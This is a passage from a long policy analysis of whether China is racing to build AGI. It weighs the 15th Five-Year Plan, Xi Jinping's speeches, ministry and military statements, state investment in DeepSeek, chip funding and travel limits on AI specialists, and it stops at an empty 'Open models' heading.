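China's planners no longer tell each factory what to make. In the last chapter of the Five-Year Plan, they explain how they expect the plan to be carried out. National ministries write more detailed plans for particular subjects. Provinces write their own plans, which they must submit to the central planning authorities to be aligned with the national one. Each year's plan covers part of the work. The central budget gives priority to the Five-Year Plan's major tasks and projects, and construction projects listed in the plan get faster approval and guaranteed land.

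None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI directly. The nearest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. This target is "anticipatory" rather than binding, which affects how hard officials push for it. The government divides responsibility for the eight binding targets, including those for carbon emissions, grain, clean air and forest cover, among particular officials. For industrial goals, it promises only to create favourable conditions.

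The clause on exploring paths to general AI has no number, deadline, budget or responsible ministry. A provincial governor is unlikely to get into trouble for neglecting it, but could for losing too much forest. The clause mostly gives permission. Science officials can cite it to justify funding a general AI laboratory, and laboratories can cite it when they apply for money.

Numerical targets carry over into local plans more readily. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (July 2026) repeats the State Council's goal of more than 90% adoption for smart devices and agents by 2030. It adds its own goal of a core "intelligent economy" industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. The targets in "AI Plus" may be vague, but the city's officials can report on them.

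Officials can also respond too eagerly. Kendra Schaefer, another DigiChina contributor, describes how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or any customers. The new plan is partly meant to stop this waste by giving the central government more control over where computing capacity goes.

Companies respond more to financial incentives than to official wording. Charles Sun, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when agencies compare bids, and that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. The state makes the choices it prefers cheaper, and companies adjust before they are required to. Sun points out that it isn't ordering them to build particular models.

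China could do more on general AI than the modest clause in its Five-Year Plan suggests. Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese climate policy, told DigiChina that the country's clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver". China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021, the first year of the previous five-year plan, and 315 gigawatts in 2025. The same could happen with general AI if companies made fast progress and officials decided to back them. The Politburo's sentence in 2023 was no longer than the clause in the Five-Year Plan, but Beijing's city government acted on it within weeks.

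### How specialists read the plan

*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note by Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the item in the 2017 plan doesn't count, even though it uses the same Chinese term. The change is smaller than the note suggests, because general AI has moved from a box of research topics into the main text.

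Schaefer offers two explanations for the cautious verb. Chinese leaders may doubt that making today's models bigger is the only route to general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still argue about. The first explanation has good support. The "AI Plus" plan called for several technical paths, the Beijing measures funded alternatives to the dominant approach, and the Five-Year Plan includes a brain-inspired system. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes a lively debate among scientists about which path will lead to general AI soonest and which are dead ends. CSET defines general AI as AI that equals or exceeds most human cognitive skills across many tasks, so on this reading the phrase "development paths" comes from a real debate about AGI.

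Costigan thinks the planners wanted to acknowledge AGI without betting on it. She notes that they left AGI out of the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, and infers that they see it as a longer-term goal. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, since an annual report has less room for research topics of any kind.

Other readers pay more attention to the rest of the plan. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and cares most about getting people to use it. Arcesati, writing shortly before the plan's adoption, also expected its main themes to be diffusion and self-reliance. But she thinks the Party sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, a remedy for everything from an ageing population to climate change. In her summary of official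 attitudes, Beijing sees AI as "the ultimate weapon in international competition", though the advantage she goes on to describe is mostly a more productive economy.

Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina collection, considers the plan much more focused on security than the 2021 one, which predated both the American chip controls and the boom in generative AI. Chorzempa was struck by how much it resembles America's AI Action Plan. Both plans describe AI as crucial to competition between the two countries and call for faster development and use. China's plan also uses military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions". Only China's plan mentions AGI, so anyone who looked just for the term would conclude that China was the one racing.

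### The four beliefs in the plans

No Chinese plan discussed here says that the first country to reach AGI gains lasting superiority. The passages on general AI discuss research and don't describe what anyone would gain from having it. In 2017, "first-mover advantage" referred to AI as a whole, and in 2026 the planners wanted to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

The planners also want China to reach "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, which is even harder to reconcile with the dominance doctrine. Co-leading is a good result if the prize is a larger economy, but if the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, co-leading would make sense only until someone built it. The goal covers science and technology as a whole, so the planners could have made an exception for AGI, but they didn't mention one.

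China's national plans don't support the belief that AGI is near. The planners follow the technology closely enough that in August 2025 they had a target for AI agents, but they have never given a date for AGI. They may just have been cautious, because publicly missing an AGI deadline would be embarrassing and China could meet its other goals without AGI.

The third belief, that a rival may be first, has some indirect support. The State Council admitted in 2017 that China was behind, and the new plan cites "fierce international competition" and calls for an end to dependence on foreign technology. Chinese planners clearly fear the harm the United States can do to China's economy by withholding chips, but that fear is about the present and would exist even if nobody had ever thought of AGI. On the fourth belief, the passages on general AI contain nothing about stopping another country from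 building it.

The plans are fairly good evidence that Chinese policy was not organised around general AI in March 2026. Because they are public, they are weaker evidence about what Xi and a few colleagues privately expect. A government that thought AGI would be decisive might keep that to itself, but China's planners have been open about wanting to lead the world in AI by 2030 and about taking unconventional measures on chips. Both alarmed Washington, so it isn't obvious why the planners would be secretive only about AGI. Xi also left AGI out of his 2025 remarks on AI to the Politburo, which Xinhua summarised in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

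The leadership could also change its mind before 2030. The Five-Year Plan provides for a midterm review, after which the State Council can propose amendments. The Party's Central Committee and then the legislature would have to approve them. A new target for general AI, with a ministry in charge and a place on the list of major projects, would be much more significant than the present clause.

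## What Xi Jinping, the ministries and the army say about AI and power

Xi Jinping's own remarks are better evidence of what he expects from AI than China's plans, which are written for thousands of officials and may not show his views. He has made three major statements about AI, to the Politburo in October 2018 and April 2025 and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Each time he treated AI as very important to China's strength but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

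### Xi's remarks to the Politburo

The first two statements come from "collective study sessions", meetings of about two hours at which an expert usually lectures the Politburo before Xi speaks. According to ChinaTalk, one professor took more than three months to prepare a lecture, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. Xinhua then publishes a summary, from which lower officials learn what Xi cares about.

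In a 2018 speech, Xi called AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He thought AI was already affecting "the structure of international politics and economics", and he wanted China to hold the high ground in its core technologies. These claims concern national power, but gaining the initiative would not end the competition. Xi also spent much of the speech on factories, schools, medicine and care for the elderly. He compared AI to the lead goose in a flock because he expected it to pull other industries along.

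Xi's boldest statement on AI to the Politburo came in 2025, though how bold it sounds depends on the translation. In CSET's translation of Xinhua's summary, he described what China must do to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) translates the phrase as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and treats it as part of a strategy that leads to AGI. The key Chinese words, 先机 and 优势, mean roughly "head start" and "advantage". People use both about ordinary business competition, and neither means "decisive". Xi went on to say that winning would require better basic research and a supply of advanced chips and software that China controls.

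Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little Xi's message had changed since 2018. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, she notes that neither AGI nor large language models appear in the summary, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an older-style researcher who works on computer vision. She suggests that newer developments may not especially interest the Politburo. But Xi's silence about AGI doesn't show that he had dismissed it. He didn't mention DeepSeek's language models either, though they had caught the leadership's attention only months earlier and were probably the reason for the session.

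Paul Triolo, in the same collection, suspects that American intentions were on Xi's mind. He describes a growing sense in Beijing that the United States means to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. If he is right, the belief that AGI would bring such an advantage could affect Chinese decisions even if China's leaders doubt it, because they would have to plan for a rival that acts on it. But Xi's published remarks don't discuss American aims. Triolo infers the fear mainly from Xi's call for Chinese chips and software, which American export controls would be enough to explain.

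Xi raised AI again on 20 January 2026, in his first formal meeting of the year with ministers. He called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. He also grouped quantum computing and biotechnology with AI as frontier technologies, much as American strategists do. Trump made almost the same comparison to the industrial revolution at the United Nations eight months later.

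### The speech in Shanghai

Xi gave his fullest public account of his views on AI so far at the World AI Conference. It was the first time he had attended in person since the conference launched in 2018, as Ma (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he placed AI in a line of inventions from the steam engine to electricity and the internet, and asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He then made four observations.

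First, Xi called AI a new engine of the world economy that was moving "from the digital world into the physical world", and he encouraged countries to share open-source technology. Second, he said that AI must be secure and "always under human control", which would take new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Third, he said that AI should not erode the differences between civilisations. Fourth, he wanted the United Nations to play an important part in governing AI, and richer countries to help poorer ones use it.

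Xi said little about Chinese power. The only figure he gave for China's progress was the size of its core "smart economy" industries, at least 1 trillion yuan. He also said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which comes close to rejecting the dominance doctrine as a goal. A leader whose country was behind would have good reason to say this whatever he believed, since he would give up nothing by saying it and would embarrass the leading country.

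Xi's complaint that other countries exaggerate AI's importance to their national security needs the same caution. His audience knew about American export controls on chips, and Ma reports that Trump had just accused China on national television of a huge theft of election data. If Xi thought AI was a decisive weapon, he could hardly have believed his own complaint, but he might still have made it in the hope of getting more chips.

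Xi's support for open source is slightly stronger evidence, because Chinese companies act on it. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, reads the speech as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open models, despite their cost and growing risks. She thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That is an ambition for commercial power, similar to the view of Sacks, who measured American success by market share. Rebecca Arcesati, in the same collection, mentions press reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models. A restriction would be more informative than the speech, although it could simply mean that Beijing had become worried about losing commercial know-how.

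### What the ministries say

China's foreign ministry goes further than Xi in playing down competition. On 5 June 2026 its spokesperson Mao Ning said that major powers should not own AI and that "contest and rivalry" should not dominate it, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Mao was responding to Western reports of a race between China and the United States. Foreign ministries say this sort of thing about any rivalry, so her statement is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders expect from AI.

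The ministry's response to the term "super intelligence" is more useful. American officials had used the term in their account of a state visit in September, and reporters asked what China thought of it. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the spokesperson said China respected the American choice and that the advancement of AI was "an ongoing process". The last part may have been a polite way of saying that AI is not superintelligent yet.

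This exchange took place on 26 September, three days before Trump ordered his agencies to adopt the term. So Chinese diplomats knew early on that the Americans were using a new name for AI, which makes Beijing less likely to mistake Trump's slogans for the announcement of a superintelligence project. Chinese military analysts may be more suspicious than the diplomats.

Yin Hejun, the science minister, has been much blunter about rivalry. He wrote the often-quoted description of AI as the "largest variable in the restructuring of overall national competitiveness" in an essay for *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the country's internet regulator. He also called AI "the new focus of global great power competition". This is probably the strongest claim about AI and national power by a Chinese minister, and it differs sharply from what Mao told reporters.

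But Yin did not argue that the ranking would become permanent once a country got far enough ahead, and the largest influence on a country's rank can keep changing it for decades. He mentioned general AI only a few times, mostly in connection with language models. Much of the essay is about balancing innovation with regulation, and he spoke favourably of Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. His claim supports the view that AI matters more to national power than any other technology, but that view is much weaker than the second belief.

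### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese army calls the kind of war it expects in the future "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争). Its theorists divide modern war into three stages. Mechanised war depended on tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatized" war added sensors, networks and precision-guided missiles. In the intelligentized stage, AI is added to all of these and helps to find targets, plan operations, steer drones and keep the army supplied. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

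Nishanth P writes in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the military part of the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises this shift, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and information networks. In its recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee asked for faster work on unmanned, intelligent forces and on ways to counter such forces, which suggests that it expects China's opponents to have them too.

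Some army writers discuss winning "mastery of intelligence" (制智权), a phrase modelled on command of the air. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who led the military's science and technology commission, warned that an army that failed to disrupt others would be disrupted itself. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese strategists who expected a "singularity" in combat, the point at which machines fight too fast for humans to keep up and commanders have to hand over more decisions to the machines.

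That singularity would be alarming, but it could happen with systems that are useless outside their military task. Command of the air is a helpful comparison, because a country that has it will probably win the battle below but has to regain it in the next war, perhaps against better aircraft. The theorists also seem to expect every major army to reach the intelligentized stage eventually, as every major army acquired tanks and radios. They describe better weapons and faster command, with large rewards for armies that develop them early.

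The army's purchases fit this reading. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. The contracts date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the army probably wouldn't advertise its most sensitive projects, so they don't rule out a later interest in AGI.

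Intelligentized warfare could still make nuclear war more likely. China relies partly on mobile missile launchers to survive a first strike, and software doesn't need to be AGI to search satellite images for them. Chinese planners could reasonably fear that American sensors will one day find too many of the launchers. But that danger would grow gradually as sensors and software improved, so it doesn't support the peak hypothesis, which requires the risk to peak just before AGI.

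### What Party readers see and foreigners don't

Mao's remarks and Yin's essay suggest that Chinese officials say one thing to foreigners and another to each other. Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in *Beijing's Two Voices in Telecommunications* (2021), where the Chinese government's foreign and domestic statements on telecoms contradicted each other on basic assumptions and goals.

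The Chinese and English official accounts of Xi's study sessions differ in a similar way, though less dramatically. The Chinese account of the 2018 session connects AI with the "initiative" in global competition, while China Daily's English account, *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), opens with economic growth. In 2025, Xinhua's Chinese headline began with self-reliance, while the English one was *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The English version did mention self-reliance in its first paragraph, but foreigners who read only the headline would have come away with a gentler impression.

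Writing for Party members is more openly competitive. A joint research team from *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, and a state research institute announced in 2026 that China had entered "the first tier" of AI development. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) called their survey *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*. In the Jamestown Foundation's translation, the Five-Year Plan states that "great power rivalry has become more complex and intense" and that China must gain the strategic initiative. That passage covers foreign relations in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's view that rivalry should not dominate AI.

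An article on the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba comes closest to Putin's remark about ruling the world. It calls AI the strategic high ground of great-power competition and says that whoever gets a head start and wins the initiative will have 更多话语权, more of a say in international affairs. The article promises the winner influence rather than rule, even though a Chinese nationalist writing for a home audience had no need to be modest.

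Foreigners who listen only to Chinese diplomats will therefore underestimate how competitive Chinese officials are about AI. The Party texts emphasize rivalry instead of cooperation, but the rivalry is mostly over industry, technology and influence. They do not reveal a hidden belief in decisive advantage. All of these texts are public, and their writers know that foreign governments translate them, so secret briefings could be very different.

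### How much silence reveals

If Xi believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, he would have several reasons not to say so. Saying so might frighten Washington into tighter export controls, or encourage Chinese companies to take risks he didn't want. His officials would then keep quiet too. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state think tank, introduced an essay in *Qiushi* by repeating Xi's formula that AI was a "strategic question" of whether China could seize its opportunities. Xi had used the formula eight years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Officials who repeat a formula for that long are showing loyalty, so their words are poor evidence of what they currently think about AI.

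Censorship makes it even harder to learn from the absence of a public debate. At a study session in November 2025, Xi called for stronger long-term control of the Chinese internet. CSET's introduction to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), concludes that he sees AI more as a help to this control than as a threat. A Chinese general who wanted to discuss attacking an American AGI project could not expect to do it in a newspaper, so the lack of such articles is almost worthless as evidence.

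AGI can be discussed openly in China. The Politburo mentioned it in 2023, the Five-Year Plan has a clause on it, and Chinese scientists argue about it publicly. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. Xi could have used the term in Shanghai without giving away a secret, so his not using it is some evidence of how he views AGI.

Suppose a leader who believed AGI was a decisive strategic prize would leave it out of 60% of his speeches, and one who didn't would leave it out of 95%. One speech that doesn't mention AGI would then lower the probability that Xi believes this from 50% to about 39%. Three would lower it to 20% if they were independent. But Xi gave all three, and the same Party machine presumably helped to write them, so a decision to avoid the subject would affect every one. The probability after all three is therefore probably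 much closer to 39% than to 20%.

### Warnings about loss of control

Chinese leaders have asked for "controllable" AI since at least 2018, but they did not always use the word as a Western safety researcher would. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for years the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control. In this sense, a system could be controllable because it ran on Chinese chips and its output followed the Party line.

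Chinese leaders have since described the risks of AI more specifically. At the Party's Third Plenum in 2024, they listed them alongside biohazards and natural disasters, according to a report in *The Economist* quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented" risks. In January 2026, at a Politburo session on future industries, he warned about losing control of new technologies in general (translated by CSIS as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*). He then applied the warning to AI in Shanghai, calling for timely measures against 失控, or loss of control, in the closing lines of *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular.

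Xi's concern about human control could apply to current AI as well as AGI. An AI agent that runs a power station or moves money can already do serious damage if it behaves unpredictably, and agents were the main theme of the conference. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. She points to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, that seemed to define human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

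The warnings may also be partly strategic. Xiaomeng Lu, another DigiChina contributor, observes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when those models were well behind the frontier. Now that the models are near it, China has more to gain from sounding responsible, especially in countries where it wants to sell AI. A country in second place also benefits if fear slows the leader down. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" over AI could become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects the most encouraging of these remarks, many of which were aimed at foreigners.

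Xi gave two of his warnings about AI to the Politburo, so they can't all have been meant only for foreign audiences. Still, not every official treated them as a priority. At China's World Internet Conference in November 2025, experts discussed the risks of advanced AI, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out its safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

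Leaders focused on AGI and leaders who see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology would be about equally likely to give these warnings, so the warnings do little to show which kind China has. They are some evidence against Chinese leaders believing that the winner would get the prize, because a leader who worries about losing control of AI has a reason to doubt it. Xi has not expressed that doubt in public. In Shanghai he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and he did not say which he would give up if China couldn't have both.

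## Whether China is racing to AGI

Analysts who read the same Chinese plans and speeches disagree about whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI, partly because "racing" is ambiguous. A government can fund AGI research without caring much who finishes first, as many governments do with fusion power. The peak hypothesis is true only if Chinese leaders want to get AGI before the United States does and would give up other things to do so.

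### The argument that China is racing

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation called AGI a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. It said the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products.

Much of Jamestown's evidence concerns local projects. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province co-hosted another that drew over 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, opened an AGI software centre in 2024. Shanghai started a programme in April 2025 covering several kinds of AGI research, including robots and brain-inspired systems.

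These examples show that Chinese officials like the term and will spend some money on it. But both competitions were for applications of general AI, which suggests the organisers meant technology companies could already use.

Jamestown also infers support for AGI from speeches in which Xi doesn't mention it. It describes his 2018 speech to the Politburo as a blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and it treats his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. By this standard, it is hard to imagine a speech that would count as evidence against a plan to build AGI.

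CSET has better evidence because its researchers looked at what Chinese scientists work on. In one study, they examined papers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working on AGI were genuine. They found a broad pool of talent, concentrated in the Beijing area, and judged that foreign contributions helped the work but did not drive it.

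This is good evidence against the view that China has no interest in AGI. It is weaker evidence that China is racing to build it, because scientists choose many of their own topics and a similar search of American papers would surely also find plenty of AGI research.

### The Wuhan programme

CSET's most striking example comes from the inland city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there that pursue AGI through "embodiment", in which an AI system learns by acting in a real or simulated environment instead of learning only from a fixed body of text. The paper is based on Chinese government notices, newspapers and the websites of the institutes involved.

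The Academy's Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced the first project in May 2021, a planned general AI platform for the city's factories, businesses and laboratories. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre reportedly had 300 companies as customers.

Peking University leads the second project, through an institute it set up in Wuhan in November 2022. The institute's chief scientist is Song-Chun Zhu, who also heads BIGAI. His team is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people fed with data about real individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies before adopting them, monitor crowds and get early warning of trouble. The developers also hope that an AI system exposed to so much human activity will keep getting smarter until it becomes AGI. They want to build values into the system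 from the start, and Hannas and colleagues expect those values to be the Party's.

Hannas and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are in a race to AGI, and that Wuhan is a trial run for the whole country. The Party would want a tool for predicting unrest whether or not it ever became AGI, so the Wuhan simulator is little evidence of how much the Party wants AGI itself. The evidence of national backing is also weak. It comes from a funding guide issued by China's main science foundation. In the passage they quote, the foundation seeks simulations of this general kind but doesn't name the Wuhan project.

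Wuhan's AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for AI, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match it. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis that same month.

Hannas and colleagues might reply that this comparison measures the wrong thing, because Zhu wants AI that can do big tasks with little data. If the approach works, chip counts will be a poor measure of Chinese progress. But so far, nearly all the progress that has alarmed governments has come from large models trained on huge clusters.

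Zhu has also disparaged the idea of an AGI race. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. He calls his own creation, Tongtong, the first AGI agent. Tongtong started as a simulated baby in a small room with toys, and has since moved on to an apartment, a kindergarten and a virtual town. This may be good science, but the Pentagon is unlikely to see it as a threat.

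### The argument that it isn't

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an anonymously written debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doesn't. The writer judged the Skeptic the winner after finding no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI within years rather than decades.

The Skeptic's best points concern how little the state asked for. After the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round. The goal was to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, and the ministry grouped general AI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. An earlier national "megaproject" for AI had spent about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

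Chan proposed three signs that would show Beijing was sprinting towards AGI: importing as many advanced American chips as it could, pooling the country's computing power under central control, and stopping its laboratories from publishing their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these.

Chan also suggests a reason. At a summit in Beijing early that year, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued that once someone proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Anyone who believes this has little reason to fear coming second. Yao speaks for a company rather than the state, but his view fits a government content to be a fast follower.

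*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from official meetings. Some delegates at the 2023 session of China's legislature had called for an AGI "moonshot", but by 2024 most saw AGI as a distant goal with little relevance to the economy. Rinehart's contrast with the United States is less convincing because he portrays American officials as obsessed with AGI, which was truer of Biden's advisers than of Trump's.

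Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke go further, arguing in The Wire China in 2025 that the race is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to ask for more power stations, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a few well-placed officials, Buchanan among them, came to think after ChatGPT's release that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

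The story that China is racing to AGI could be true even though it came from Americans who stood to gain from it. But its origins explain how so many Americans became confident of it with so little evidence from China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, so they have an interest in the question too. Still, their main factual claim, that there was no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project, agrees with what ChinaTalk and Chan found separately.

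### What the companies want and who pays

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more than the government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and expects a self-improving superintelligence to follow.

Jamestown cites Wu's prediction as a sign of what the Party-state believes. But Wu has given a simpler reason for his interest, which is that half of the world's output is wages, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. This is a pitch to investors, and not all Chinese executives make it. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

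In early 2025, it was easy to separate DeepSeek's ambitions from the state's because its parent, a hedge fund, provided all its funding. That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang led the round himself and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI.

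By late November DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records that list two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, as investors.

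The Chinese state therefore now owns part of a company whose stated aim is AGI. This is the best new evidence for Jamestown's side. But state investors also like to own part of successful companies, and phone companies want customers for their data centres. The battery maker CATL invested in the same round, and nobody takes its investment as a sign that it expects AGI to decide the balance of power.

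The sums are also modest by American standards. ChinaTalk's figures from early 2025 give the general picture.

| Source of money | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China support for AI | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI hardware | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Amazon's capital spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft's capital spending in 2024 | $75.6 billion | $75.6 billion |
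| Google's capital spending in 2024 | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion |

The Bank of China's programme is the largest piece of state funding, but its details make it look less like a bet on AGI. It includes loans, bonds, leasing and insurance as well as equity, so companies will have to pay much of the money back. It covers chips, data and computing centres, but also robots, drones, new materials and manufacturing with living cells, a much wider range than a programme aimed mainly at AGI would cover. Nobody can say exactly what share goes to spreading AI through the economy, because the same data centre can train frontier models and run everyday applications for customers.

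A third state chip fund, worth $47 billion, is just as hard to interpret, since China needs chips for much besides AGI.

ChinaTalk's judgment that the funding gap is enormous still holds, though some of its figures are now badly out of date. It put no major Chinese AI start-up above $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion, but that is roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend every two weeks in 2026.

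### Is there a central project?

A country with less money could still race by concentrating its resources. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. Instead the chips went to many smaller clusters, a lot of them underused. American export controls can explain why China has fewer chips than it wants, but not why it spread them across so many clusters.

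Beijing wants to connect the country's data centres into a national network. Chan describes this as a slow effort to make better use of scattered capacity, and he found no sign that the state was taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent. According to High Capacity, Chan's newsletter, state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab do important basic research, train people and help set standards, which makes them more like national research institutes than an AGI programme.

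All these analysts could have missed a secret project. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, considers what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a model with exceptional hacking skills. The company might publish the model or give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the state might keep it secret for its own use. Three of the four writers put the chance of the state keeping it secret at 10% to 20%, and the fourth, Irene Zhang, put it at 45%.

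Zhang points out that China has hidden strategic programmes before. It kept its nuclear and missile programmes highly classified, and under Mao it built whole secret cities in the west of the country for its defence industry. An AI model is easier to hide than a mine, since satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or what they are doing. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, she adds that a 2025 guide from China's internet regulator tells officials not to put secrets into ordinary AI models, in wording that implies other models are cleared to handle them.

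Zhang is right that secrecy is possible, but approving a model for classified paperwork is a much smaller undertaking than a Manhattan Project. These odds also concern what the state would do with a future model, not whether it is already building AGI. As Zhang says, China has a limited number of star AI researchers, and most know one another. If the state had moved many of them into a hidden laboratory, their colleagues would probably have noticed, though foreigners might not have heard for a while.

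### Travel limits

The strongest evidence that Beijing treats AI as strategic is that it restricts foreign travel by the people who build it. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) summarises a series of Bloomberg reports on these restrictions. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. By late September officials were telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for a short holiday.

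New national rules made this easier. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that from 15 September, the authorities could ban anyone they judged a danger to China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state-owned companies. It is now extending similar restrictions to employees of private AI companies.

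This annoys the people China most needs, makes it harder for them to learn from foreign colleagues, and gives ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before they become important enough for the government to stop them. A government that saw AI as just another industry would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks.

But the travel limits also cover chip executives, so they are not specifically about AGI. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials' fear of losing talent grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. The limits make sense as a way to keep commercially valuable talent and companies in China, whatever Beijing thinks about AGI.

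### Open models

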